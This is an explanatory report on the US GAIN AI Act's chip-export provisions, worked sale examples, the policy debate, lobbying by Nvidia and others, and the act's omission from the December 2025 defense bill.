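The narrow description is right about American priority in all three versions. Some of the confusion probably came from the Senate text's license requirement, which covered far more countries than the certification did. The later bills dropped that broad requirement and covered any company located or headquartered in a country of concern, or with its ultimate parent there. They also replaced the intelligence assessment with BIS's published lists of embargoed countries, and named Hong Kong and Macau.

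The table shows what each version would have required for five buyers, leaving aside BIS's other rules.

| Buyer | Senate-passed text | H.R. 5885 and S. 3150 |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | Nothing | Nothing |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | License | Nothing |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License | License and certification |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Nothing | License and certification |
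| Chinese company in China | License and certification | License and certification |

The entries for Malaysia assume that the Director of National Intelligence had not identified it as a host for an embargoed country's military. The Senate text was weakest on subsidiaries, because a Chinese company could have ordered chips for a data center in Singapore without Americans getting a first chance at them. Feith later complained about a similar gap in BIS's enforcement.

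The price certification could still have affected customers in allied countries. A chipmaker selling to China could not have given a German customer a better deal on the same chip than it gave Americans. But the German customer would not have had to wait for Americans to decide whether they wanted the chips it was trying to buy.

### A Chinese order for the B30A

In 2025 Nvidia was developing the B30A, a chip for China from its Blackwell generation, which succeeded the generation of the H100 and H20. MacKenzie described it as more powerful than the H100, which has the same computing speed as the H200 and therefore a TPP of 15,832. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the B30A would have one processor die (the piece of silicon that does the computing) and be about half as powerful as the two-die B300, Nvidia's top server chip at the time. Nvidia had not published specifications, but a chip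 near this level would be far above the bill's limits.

Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai orders 10,000 B30As at $20,000 each, for a total of $200 million (these figures are invented). Suppose also that the B30A has one die of the same kind as the B300's two, and that no American customer is waiting for Nvidia chips. Under the Senate-passed text, the sale would go as follows.

1. Nvidia needs a license because China is not exempt, and needs the certification because China is under an arms embargo.
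2. Nvidia posts a notice offering 10,000 chips at $20,000 each, and waits 15 business days, or about three weeks.
3. Two American companies respond. One wants 3,000 chips and the other wants 1,000. Nvidia must give them preference, which leaves 6,000 chips, worth $120 million, for the Shanghai company.
4. Nvidia checks for a backlog of B30As and comparable chips. The B300 is probably comparable, since it belongs to the same generation and does the same work. There is no backlog of either.
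5. Nvidia checks its production plans. The 6,000 chips need as many dies as 3,000 B300s, but it has capacity to spare and doesn't foresee a shortage for Americans.
6. Nvidia confirms that no foreign customer is getting a better price or better terms.
7. Nvidia signs the certification and applies, and BIS begins its usual review.

The fourth step could cause a problem because Nvidia has just accepted American requests for 4,000 chips and may not have delivered them when it applies. If BIS counted every unfilled request as a backlog, Americans who used their right of first refusal could block the rest of the sale. The later bills avoid this because they don't treat a new order as late until the standard delivery time has passed.

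Even with a valid certification, Nvidia would probably not have gotten the license under the rules in force in 2025. The B30A's TPP is well over 4,800, and BIS applied a presumption of denial to exports of such chips to China. The sense of Congress also recommended denial. The certification would have mattered if the administration had decided to allow the sale anyway, as it had with the H20.

Now suppose that an American cloud company ordered 5,000 B300s nine months ago for delivery within six months, and is still waiting. Nvidia posts the same notice for the B30As, and this time nobody responds, because the American company wants the stronger B300. Nvidia has honored the right of first refusal, but if the B300 is comparable to the B30A, Nvidia can't certify that it has no backlog, and BIS must deny the application.

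The 5,000 late B300s need 10,000 dies, as many as the Shanghai company's order. The sponsors had this conflict in mind, and the bill would have worked as they intended. But it set no minimum order size, so a late American order for ten B300s would also have blocked all 10,000 B30As. Nvidia would have had to fill the American order first, or persuade BIS that the chips weren't comparable or that so small an order wasn't a backlog.

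### Whether this amounted to a ban

While chips were scarce, the Senate-passed text would have come close to banning sales to China of any chip comparable to one that Americans were waiting for. If Americans were waiting many months for the latest chips, as the sponsors asserted in the bill's sense of Congress, then the makers of those chips had a backlog and could not honestly certify that they had none. The right of first refusal, which gave the bill its "Americans first" image, would hardly have mattered, because the backlog test would have stopped the sale even if no American wanted the chips on offer.

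The bill would have changed little for the B30A unless the administration first lifted its own restrictions. It would have had more effect on the H20, which the administration had already approved, but the outcome would have depended on which chips counted as comparable. Americans waiting for Blackwell chips might not have wanted the H20, and if BIS had compared chips by performance, Nvidia could have kept selling the H20 to China during a Blackwell shortage.

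S. 3150 would have made that harder in one respect, because it counted chips as comparable if they used a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply". Nvidia's older and newer server chips both rely on advanced packaging from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage of either could have linked an H20 sale to a late Blackwell order.

However, its definition of a backlog was looser. The American order in the example is three months past its promised date, but it might not count as a backlog if nine months had become a standard wait in the industry. Long waits can become standard in a long shortage, so the Shanghai company might have received its chips while the American company was still waiting. Whether S. 3150 worked as a ban would therefore have depended heavily on BIS's guidance. An administration that wanted to sell to China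 could have written lenient guidance, although it could not have waived the certification.

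## Senate passage and the case for and against the GAIN AI Act

Wicker included the GAIN AI Act in the manager's amendment he proposed for the Senate defense bill in early September 2025. The bill then stalled for a month because senators who wanted votes on their own amendments objected to moving forward. On October 9, the two parties agreed on which amendments would get votes. The Senate adopted Wicker's amendment that day and passed the bill 77 to 20.

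### One vote on 1,098 items

The 77–20 vote is poor evidence of how much support the GAIN AI Act had. Wicker told the Senate that the bill contained 1,098 items from individual members (Congressional Record, 2025). The Armed Services Committee had approved 985 of them, and Wicker's September text added 49 more. The Congressional Record's daily summary lists no roll call on that text, so no senator had to go on record about chip sales.

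Warren voted against the bill that contained her amendment. The same day, in a statement quoted by Washington Technology, she praised the Senate for adopting the amendment. At least some of the other no votes were also unrelated to chips. One senator, who had never before opposed a defense bill, objected to the Trump administration's use of the military for domestic law enforcement.

In September, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans to drop the provision, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). They kept it, but the House and Senate still had to negotiate a common text, so a Republican who disliked the provision could let it pass in October and oppose it during those negotiations.

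### Who wanted the bill and what they had at stake

Banks and Warren had different reasons for sponsoring the bill. Banks wanted the United States to secure its lead in AI before selling critical technology to adversaries. Warren talked about small businesses and startups waiting in line behind Chinese tech giants. Cotton endorsed the bill in September, according to *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025). When Banks introduced the revised version in November, the cosponsors also included Schumer, Pennsylvania Republican Dave McCormick and Delaware Democrat Chris Coons.

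Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass, a conservative think tank, made the fullest public case for the bill in a September 9 letter to senators. Several former security officials signed another letter in the week of Trump's late-October meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* names Feith and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, among the signatories.

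The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-November that, among companies that buy chips, Microsoft had publicly backed the bill, officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they supported it, and the AI company Anthropic also backed it. Meta and Google had taken no position. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its questions, according to BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports*.

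Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Amazon and Microsoft had welcomed changes to the bill, which gives some support to the claim about Amazon. The evidence on Anthropic is thinner. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly favored export controls, but Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reported shortly before the Senate vote that none of the leading AI developers had published a formal statement on the act. Anthropic took a much more public stand in September 2026, when it left a trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, because the group was trying to strip three later export control bills from the next NDAA (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Its departure is consistent with support for the GAIN AI Act but doesn't prove it.

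Amazon and Microsoft buy enormous numbers of AI chips, so they had a lot to gain from a bill that would have put them ahead of Chinese customers. The revised version would also have let trusted American companies send chips to their own data centers abroad without the usual license. Fedasiuk (2025), in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, argues that this exemption explains their support, and thinks they already met most of its requirements. The text the Senate passed had no such exemption, so the two companies may have been backing the revised bill rather than the version in the NDAA.

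Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, also relied less on Nvidia than its rivals did because it used chips from Amazon and Google. That may have made it easier for the company to speak up. MacKenzie told Transformer that AI companies stayed quiet because Nvidia could move them to the back of the line. He gave no example of Nvidia doing this.

Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China, where, according to Fedasiuk, customers often pay premium prices and bargain less hard than the big American cloud companies. Two trade groups took the same side in letters to congressional leaders: the Semiconductor Industry Association, through its president, John Neuffer (2025), and ITI (2025), which represents 80 technology companies. The government also had a financial interest, because the August deal on the H20 and MI308 entitled it to 15% of the proceeds from selling those chips to China.

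### The evidence of a chip shortage

The sponsors' case depended on American customers going without chips. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass noted that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked out for about the next 12 months. They also cited repeated delivery delays and a forecast that advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, would limit supply through 2028. They quoted Huang, who told investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out", including the H100 and H200.

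Nvidia replied that it would "never deprive American customers" to serve the rest of the world and that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, had said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

Huang's remark is weaker evidence than it looks. In Transformer's version, it begins "The buzz is" and describes startups scrambling for capacity. Nvidia later said that chip sales and cloud rentals were different things. A startup that can't rent an H100 from a cloud company isn't necessarily waiting for Nvidia to deliver one. The Blackwell backlog was a real queue for new chips, but the figure dated from when the product was just coming to market and was almost a year old by the time the bill's supporters cited it.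 The technology analyst Paul Triolo also argued that a wait of several months might be normal for chips this complicated.

Gregory Allen of CSIS made a better argument for the sponsors' case that doesn't depend on the length of the queue. He said that since 2022 demand for Nvidia's chips had far exceeded what TSMC could supply. If so, somebody else, probably an American, would have bought any chip sold to China. The same reasoning weakens the complaint that controls deprive Nvidia of money for research, because Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere, though perhaps at a lower price.

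Nvidia replied that the chips weren't interchangeable and that selling the H20 had "no impact" on its ability to supply other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, thought this made little sense because Nvidia could use the same components and factories to build Blackwell chips for Americans. Whether H20 sales reduced the supply of other chips probably depends on when Nvidia made the H20s. It already had a large stock of them when the government restricted sales in April 2025, and selling that stock would have required no factory capacity. Making new H20s could have reduced the supply of other chips to the extent that memory and packaging, which the H20 also needs, were the bottleneck.

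By late 2025 the bottleneck may have been power or space rather than chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes two executives from October earnings calls. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the bottleneck might be power and could later move to chips. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said her company had been short of space or power, and not really of chips. These statements are striking because both companies reportedly backed the bill. They may not apply to smaller buyers, who have less bargaining power with suppliers.

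Supporters replied that if Nvidia had plenty of chips, it could fill every American order and then sell to China. This argument holds fairly well for the revised bill, which counted only late orders as a backlog, but less well for the text the Senate passed. Neuffer warned that chipmakers build many chips to order, and that the government might treat ordinary manufacturing time as a backlog. In that case, Nvidia could have failed the test even without a shortage.

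Demand for the newest chips probably exceeded supply for much of 2024 and 2025, but the evidence that H20 sales kept Americans waiting is weak. None of this evidence covers 2026. The Senate text had no end date, so it would have applied during later shortages and gluts.

### Huawei's output and the Chinese market

Sacks wanted American chips and software to dominate the world market. He worried that in five years much of the developing world might run on Huawei's computers and DeepSeek's models. In his view, the Biden administration had assumed that China couldn't make enough chips to export, and that it could therefore burden American companies with little downside. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported that Nvidia and administration officials also argued that selling to Chinese companies kept them dependent on American technology.

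How much this matters depends on how many chips Huawei, China's leading chip designer, can make. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and deliver most or all of them within China. The median CNAS estimate was that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If both numbers are about right, smuggling alone supplied 70% as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025.

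Output was growing, however. ITI cited an August 2025 Financial Times report that China was seeking to triple its production of AI chips. A chip executive said in the report that domestic supply wouldn't be a problem for long, given the capacity due in 2026. Tripling Kessler's maximum for Huawei would give 600,000 chips. But Feith's figure of 1% to 2% of American AI computing capacity was an estimate for 2026, so it should already include most of this growth. Even if Huawei tripled its output again, it would reach only 3% to 6% of the American level for 2026.

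Given these numbers, the GAIN AI Act probably wouldn't have helped Huawei much in the short run. Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, so a competitor leaving the market wouldn't lead it to make more. It could charge more and invest the extra profit, but new factories take years to build, and Huawei's suppliers can't freely buy the machines for them.

Fedasiuk argues that selling American chips to China would bring about the outcome Sacks feared, because each one sold there frees up a Huawei chip for sale abroad. This would be true if Chinese companies needed a fixed number of chips. But he also writes that Chinese AI companies name computing power as their one bottleneck. Such companies would probably buy both Nvidia and Huawei chips, so the main effect of the sales would be more computing power in China.

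Sacks's argument is stronger over the long term. Programmers who learn to work with Nvidia's chips tend to keep using them, and engineers who have to use Huawei's chips will improve the software for later buyers. Fedasiuk himself thinks Huawei's products could become competitive abroad within a few years. But the Chinese government was pushing companies toward domestic chips whatever Congress did, as its August campaign against the H20 had shown.

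### The comparison with the Diffusion Rule

Critics also said the bill would drive away customers far from China. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argued in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* that it would bring back key features of the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia made the same comparison and called the Diffusion Rule "doomer science fiction". Allen, also at CSIS, however, defended the reasoning behind the bill.

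Howell's comparison is partly wrong. He says the Diffusion Rule made American chip companies keep at least half of their AI production for domestic users, but the 50% requirement covered where American cloud companies installed their computing power if they wanted advance approval to build data centers around the world. The rule did not give American buyers first refusal on chips, and the GAIN AI Act did not cap how much computing power a country could have. The closest match to the 50% requirement was in the revised bill's exemption for trusted companies, which Howell doesn't discuss.

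The chip industry's argument about licenses was stronger. Neuffer wrote that the provision would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries and to chips that did not then need a license, such as those for gaming consoles. He also said it would interfere with routine transfers within companies, and that customers would turn to foreign suppliers if American ones seemed unreliable. Banks responded that the bill would not restrict exports to allies, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that it placed "no restrictions" on partners and allies.

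Supporters correctly said that allies would not have had to wait behind American buyers. But their claim that the Senate text put no restrictions on partners was wrong, because a Thai or Philippine company would have needed a license it didn't need before. The binding text let BIS grant those licenses, but the sense of Congress in Banks's amendment recommended denying licenses for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and did not limit that recommendation to adversaries. ITI warned that BIS was already short of resources and asked Congress to fund it properly before giving it more work. Sacks said Huawei would fill purchase orders while American companies filled out forms.

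Some of the disagreement may also come from an earlier draft, since critics who wrote in the first days of September may have been attacking a broader proposal than the one the Senate passed. Gizmodo quotes a version of the bill's policy statement that recommends restricting exports to "foreign entities" in general for as long as Americans are waiting for the same chips. In the text Banks and Warren filed on September 2, that recommendation covers only exports of less advanced chips to buyers in countries of concern. ITI's letter, written six days later, still referred to the bill by an earlier amendment number.

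The revised bills dropped the broad license requirement and excluded gaming chips, which addressed most of this criticism. According to Fedasiuk, they also let the Commerce Department update the technical thresholds, which Neuffer had complained were already outdated and would be fixed in law. Fedasiuk expected the exemption for trusted companies to speed up American data center projects in places like Abu Dhabi and Singapore. The exemption would have helped American cloud companies, but not an Emirati company that wanted to buy and run its own chips. Sacks's general point about allies was sound, but by November the sponsors had already replaced the version it applied to.

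### Prices and obstructive orders

A right of first refusal can lower the price a seller gets. Negotiating a big purchase takes time and money, so buyers have less reason to make a good offer, or any offer, if they know someone else can take the deal at the last minute. Brookings applied this argument to the GAIN AI Act and added that public notices would reveal Nvidia's prices to foreign chipmakers, which could then undercut them.

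Under the Senate text, an American buyer using the right of first refusal had to match the foreign buyer's terms, so Nvidia would have received the same price for any chip an American claimed. Nvidia would have lost more from the backlog test. Suppose a Chinese company offers $20,000 each for 10,000 chips, while Americans pay $18,000 for the same model and some of their orders are late (these prices are invented). No American matches the Chinese offer, so the right of first refusal has no effect. But Nvidia can't certify that it has no backlog, so it has to fill the $18,000 orders first. If those orders take all 10,000 chips, it earns $20 million less than it would have from the Chinese sale.

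Nvidia would have little financial reason to prefer Chinese buyers unless they paid well above the American price. If the government took 15% of each Chinese sale, as it had arranged for the H20, Nvidia would keep $17,000 from a chip sold in China for $20,000, less than it would get by selling the chip to an American buyer for $18,000. The Chinese price would have to be about 18% higher than the American one for Nvidia to earn the same from either sale.

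Brookings's worry about lower bids also depends on Chinese buyers being able to find other suppliers easily. In 2025 they mostly couldn't, since Huawei had so few chips to sell. They would probably have kept bidding for Nvidia's chips even with a fair chance of losing the deal. This would change if Chinese chips became better and more plentiful.

Neuffer also warned that chipmakers would have to reveal information about customers, and that sharing it among competitors raised antitrust problems. This complaint was stronger against the Senate-passed text than against Banks's revised bill. Brookings published its commentary in December and quoted the revised bill's definition of backlog. By then, Banks had dropped the price disclosure. Competitors would still have learned something from a notice that chips were for sale, but much less.

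Neuffer's more serious charge was that any American could hold up an export indefinitely just by signaling an interest in buying. He didn't say who would do this, but a rival chipmaker might want to spoil Nvidia's sale, or an AI company might want to keep chips from a Chinese competitor. The Senate text made this easy because it required no deposit and had no rule for dealing with people who asked for chips and never paid for them.

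The sponsors evidently took this seriously, since the revised bills required buyers to follow through on their requests and tightened the definition of a backlog. The House version also told the Commerce Department to set criteria for bad-faith requests, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 5885 (119th) Bill Overview*. A company could still have obstructed a sale by buying the chips, but in the example above, claiming the whole shipment would have cost $200 million.

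The revisions did not solve the problem with the 12-month forecast. Brookings pointed out that regulators would judge the forecast after they knew how demand had turned out, and that a delay at an outside factory could create a backlog that was not the chipmaker's fault. Reasonable foresight is a familiar legal standard, but a cautious company might still have sold less to China than the bill allowed.

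### Protecting American buyers under a security law

Finally, critics objected to the principle behind the bill. Howell called it protectionism, arguing that the original controls kept dangerous technology from China, while this bill would ration weaker chips that the government already let China buy, to benefit American customers. Neuffer called the bill an unprecedented expansion of the scope and intent of export controls, and noted that some of the chips had little demand in the United States.

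How long American companies wait for chips doesn't affect whether the H20 was safe to sell to China, so a queue makes little sense as a way to sort harmful exports from harmless ones. If the chip was dangerous, the government shouldn't have allowed the sale just because no American wanted it.

Supporters could answer that the risk came from each side's total computing power, not from what any single chip could do. On this view, a chip sold to an American AI company instead of a Chinese one both adds to American computing power and limits China's, and the gain is largest when chips are scarce. Fedasiuk argues that many Chinese customers for American chips work with the Chinese military, and that Chinese companies trying to displace American ones should be the last to get a scarce product. Nvidia denies that the Chinese military uses its chips.

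Both sides could find support in ECRA's statement of policy, which limits export controls to what national security and foreign policy require. It also says that national security depends on American leadership in technology, which in turn depends on American companies being competitive in world markets. The sponsors could cite the part about leadership, and Nvidia the part about competitiveness. Restricting exports to protect domestic supply was not entirely new either. BIS's regulations include "short supply" controls, which cover unprocessed western red cedar among other things. But those controls openly serve an economic purpose, and nobody defends them on national security grounds.

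There was also a political reason to write the bill this way. Trump had approved the H20 sales, and few Republicans wanted to oppose him openly. Banks's spokesperson told Axios that the senator trusted the president's judgment on China. MacKenzie described the bill to Axios as a way for Congress to regain some control over exports to China without contradicting the president's H20 policy. Howell may therefore have had the motive backward. For at least some supporters, putting American customers first was a politically safer way to restrict sales they already considered dangerous.

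Some officials considered the act unnecessary because the Commerce Department already had the power to restrict these exports, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. The department did have that power, but the act's supporters objected that it had approved exports of the H20, and they wanted a rule it could not waive.

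## The campaign against the GAIN AI Act and its removal, September to December 2025

The White House tried twice to stop the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025, it asked Senate Republicans to remove the act from their defense bill, but they kept it. It tried again in November, when a few leaders were writing the final text and could omit a provision without a vote. By December 3, the act was no longer in the bill.

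### Sacks's appeal and the trade truce

By September 26, Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to drop the act. The administration argued that the act would burden foreign buyers with regulation and drive them toward other suppliers, particularly Chinese ones, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Akin reported a further concern that the act would conflict with the recent deals on selling chips to China. That concern was well founded, since the act's backlog test could have blocked the H20 sales the government had just approved.

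Sacks had a hard case to make against the act in the Senate. Both leaders of the Armed Services Committee, Wicker and Reed, backed it, according to Mintz, and majority leader John Thune was trying to move the stalled defense bill under a deal that allowed only 17 amendments on the floor. Warren, the act's Democratic sponsor, was also questioning whether Sacks should still be in his job. On September 17, she and seven other members of Congress asked whether he had exceeded the 130 workdays a year that the law allows a "special government employee", a temporary official who can keep a private-sector job.

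After the Senate passed its bill on October 9, Banks kept revising the act. "We've made it stronger in a lot of ways," he said on October 23, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025). This was only partly true, because the new definition of "backlog" made it easier for chipmakers to certify a sale.

A week later, on October 30, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a trade truce. China suspended for a year the export controls on rare earths it had announced on October 9. The United States cut some tariffs and suspended, also for a year, a new BIS rule that extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

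The administration could offer to suspend that rule because BIS had written it, but it could not have suspended the GAIN AI Act. A president who wanted to keep bargaining with China therefore had a reason to oppose the act, whatever he thought of Nvidia's sales. This is an inference from the terms of the truce, and Axios did not report it as the White House's motive. Sacks had been working against the act for at least a month before the truce, so the truce could not have started the opposition, but it may help explain why more of the White House joined him in November.

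Congress remained interested in China while the US and Chinese governments negotiated. China-related bills made up a larger share of all bills introduced in the second half of 2025 than in the first, according to the *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* from ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies US-China relations.

Nvidia did not get everything it wanted from the administration that autumn. Huang had asked Trump to discuss AI chip sales with Xi, which set off a fight inside the administration that Huang lost, according to Axios. Trump had suggested he was open to selling China a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, but key cabinet members opposed the idea.

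### The White House takes the campaign to House leaders

On November 19, Axios reported that the White House Office of Legislative Affairs had joined Sacks's effort. The office handles the president's dealings with Congress, so lawmakers could tell that the opposition came from the White House as a whole and not just from one adviser. Officials were calling key lawmakers, including House majority leader Steve Scalise, to tell them to oppose the act. Axios concluded that the act's chances of inclusion in the defense bill were "slim to none".

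The next day, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) also reported that White House officials were urging members of Congress to reject the measure. Both outlets relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, four of them in Axios's case. The White House did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Some of the same people may have talked to both outlets, so the two stories may not be independent. Both are consistent with what Sacks had been doing since September and with his public argument on X that Washington should ease export controls.

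Scalise was a good target for the officials because House leaders only had to refuse to accept the act, which had never been in the House bill. In September, by contrast, Sacks had needed senators to remove a provision that their own committee chairman had added.

### What Nvidia spent on lobbying

Companies must disclose their federal lobbying spending every quarter, and lobbying firms must disclose what they earn from it. Nvidia spent $640,000 in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025, nearly eight times as much, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Issue One, a nonprofit that works on money in politics, counts $6.19 million since the company resumed federal lobbying in December 2022, 80% of it in 2025. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, gives a slightly higher total for 2025, $4.97 million.

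Most of the increase came in the second half of the year. Nvidia tripled its spending from $620,000 in the second quarter to $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). It spent $1.46 million in the fourth quarter, according to the filing reproduced by the financial data company Quiver Quantitative.

Banks later put Nvidia's lobbying at $5 million, which is correct to within rounding for all of 2025 but too high for the fight against his bill. Nvidia fought the bill in the third and fourth quarters, when it reported spending $3.36 million on all its lobbying, including on energy, quantum computing and workforce policy. The filings do not divide the money by bill, so they show only that Nvidia spent less than $3.36 million on the GAIN AI Act, not counting any fees to outside firms that its own figures leave out.

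The fourth-quarter filing lists the Chip Security Act and the defense bill "including S.A. 3505", a Senate amendment, but does not name the GAIN AI Act. S.A. 3505 was presumably Banks's amendment, since he filed his two days before Wicker proposed the substitute, number 3748.

Nvidia also hired outside lobbyists. The Vogel Group (2025), which had Nvidia as a client from August 5, reported $40,000 from the company for the third quarter. BGR Government Affairs (2026), which had Nvidia as a client from August 14, reported $120,000 for the fourth quarter. BGR's five-person team for Nvidia included a former deputy chief of staff and a former legislative director to Wicker. Two of the five had worked on legislative affairs for a president. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles federal filings, lists another $320,000 over four filings from The Nickles Group.

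There is little evidence that Nvidia's hiring of Wicker's former aides at BGR affected the act. Nvidia hired the firm more than two weeks before Banks filed his amendment, while it was also working out the H20 deal with the administration. In its filing, BGR described the work as trade issues in semiconductors and AI, and reported contacting the House and the Senate without naming any member. Wicker put the act in the Senate bill after Nvidia had hired his former aides, and kept it there when Sacks objected. They may have had more success with him in the final negotiations, but the filing doesn't show whether they did.

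Nvidia spent much less on lobbying than the large companies on the other side. In the table, Nvidia's fourth-quarter figure comes from the filing, which is more precise. The other figures come from two Axios tallies, the later of which is *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

| Company | Third quarter 2025 | Fourth quarter 2025 | Reported position on the act |
|---|---|---|---|
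| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.6 million | For |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | $2.4 million | For |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | $0.84 million | For |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.46 million | Against |

The three reported supporters spent $15.2 million on lobbying in those six months, about four and a half times as much as Nvidia. These companies lobby on many subjects, and Amazon may hardly have pushed for the act, since it reportedly supported it privately, but chip exports were among Nvidia's most important subjects. Still, the totals make it hard to argue that Nvidia simply outspent its opponents.

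There is little evidence of Anthropic's position on the GAIN AI Act. The company listed the bill in its third-quarter lobbying disclosure, according to Axios, so it was working on the bill while the Senate was considering it, but companies don't have to disclose which side they took.

### Huang's meetings on December 3

On December 3, Huang met Trump and then spoke privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters he had discussed export controls with the president, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025). Huang also spoke to reporters outside Speaker Mike Johnson's office.

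Huang publicly supported the principle behind the GAIN AI Act but opposed the act itself. He told the reporters that Nvidia supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that he also called the act "even more detrimental" to the United States than the AI Diffusion Rule and said lawmakers were "wise" to back away from it. He said Nvidia could not keep offering China degraded chips because the Chinese would not accept them. This was an argument for selling China a better chip than the H20, and the White House was already considering whether to allow sales of the H200.

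Senators gave vague accounts of the meeting. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, called it a "very healthy discussion" and said Nvidia understood that export controls mattered for national security. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, skipped it, saying he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on whether to sell chips to China. Warren, the committee's top Democrat, complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans in secret and asked for a public hearing. She was still asking for one in 2026. Huang declined to testify at a hearing on June 11 and later had a private dinner with Republican senators, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026).

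Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025), published at 12:50 p.m. in Washington the same day, reported that the act would be left out of the defense bill. A fuller version of the story, Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, attributes the news to one person familiar with the bill and adds that the situation could still change. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* cites two unnamed sources who also did not expect the act to be in the final text.

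Negotiators had evidently left the act out by midday on December 3, and the White House had been calling lawmakers for at least two weeks. The meetings that day therefore probably did not cause the act's removal, even though the news came the same day. Huang's visit may have helped keep the act from being restored at the last minute. It probably did more for the H200, which Trump approved for sale to China five days later.

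### How the act disappeared without a vote

Four Armed Services leaders negotiated the final text: Wicker and Reed for the Senate, and Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, and Adam Smith, a Washington Democrat, for the House. Because they were writing a new document, they could remove the GAIN AI Act simply by leaving it out.

Bloomberg had expected the text on Friday, December 5. The House Armed Services Committee released it on Sunday night, December 7, according to MeriTalk, although the Congressional Research Service dates the release to December 8. The text, more than 3,000 pages long, omitted the GAIN AI Act but included new limits on American investment in Chinese technology.

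The leaders used an unrelated bill, S. 1071, to carry the text through Congress. It originally required the Secretary of Veterans Affairs to remove one man's remains from a national cemetery in Texas. Because the Senate had already sent the bill to the House, the House could replace its contents with the defense text and send it back, and the Senate would then only need to agree to the change.

On December 10, the House adopted a rule for debating S. 1071 and five other bills by 215 to 211. The rule treated the negotiated text as already "adopted" in place of the cemetery bill, so members never voted separately on the substitution. The Congressional Record lists no amendments to the new text and one attempt to send the bill to the Armed Services Committee, which failed by 209 to 216. The House then passed the bill by 312 to 112, with 197 Republicans and 115 Democrats in favor, according to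 *$900 Billion NDAA* (2025), an article on Military.com.

In the Senate, Thune had attached amendments to the motion to accept the House text, including one that would only have changed the enactment date. Majority leaders often do this to fill the slots for amendments so that other senators can't offer their own. On December 17 he withdrew that motion, as the Congressional Record shows, and the Senate accepted the House text unchanged. Trump signed the bill the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025).

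The Senate passed a defense bill with the GAIN AI Act in October and one without it in December, both by 77 to 20. A senator who voted no in December because the act was missing would have been opposing a $900 billion bill that included a military pay raise.

The Armed Services leaders also published an explanatory statement, printed in the House section of the Congressional Record for December 10. It has the same standing as a conference committee's statement. In recent years these statements have listed many provisions left out of the agreement. A typical entry describes the provision and records that the other chamber's bill had nothing similar and that the agreement does not include it. It doesn't explain why the provision was left out, who objected, or whether the White House called lawmakers about it.

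### Who stopped it

The lack of a House counterpart is the easiest explanation to document. Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) recorded that the bill the House passed on September 10 did not contain the act. The vote came more than two weeks before the reports of Sacks's appeal, so the act already had a problem in the House before the White House campaign became public.

A provision could still become law if only one chamber's defense bill contained it. Like the GAIN AI Act, the FIGHT China Act, a bill from Texas Republican John Cornyn to restrict American investment in Chinese technology, was in the Senate's defense bill but not the House's. Nextgov/FCW reported that negotiators were expected to include it anyway, and the final law did contain investment limits of this kind. The GAIN AI Act even had a House version by then, H.R. 5885. But one of Nextgov/FCW's sources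 said the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, while FIGHT had strong support among lawmakers in the negotiations.

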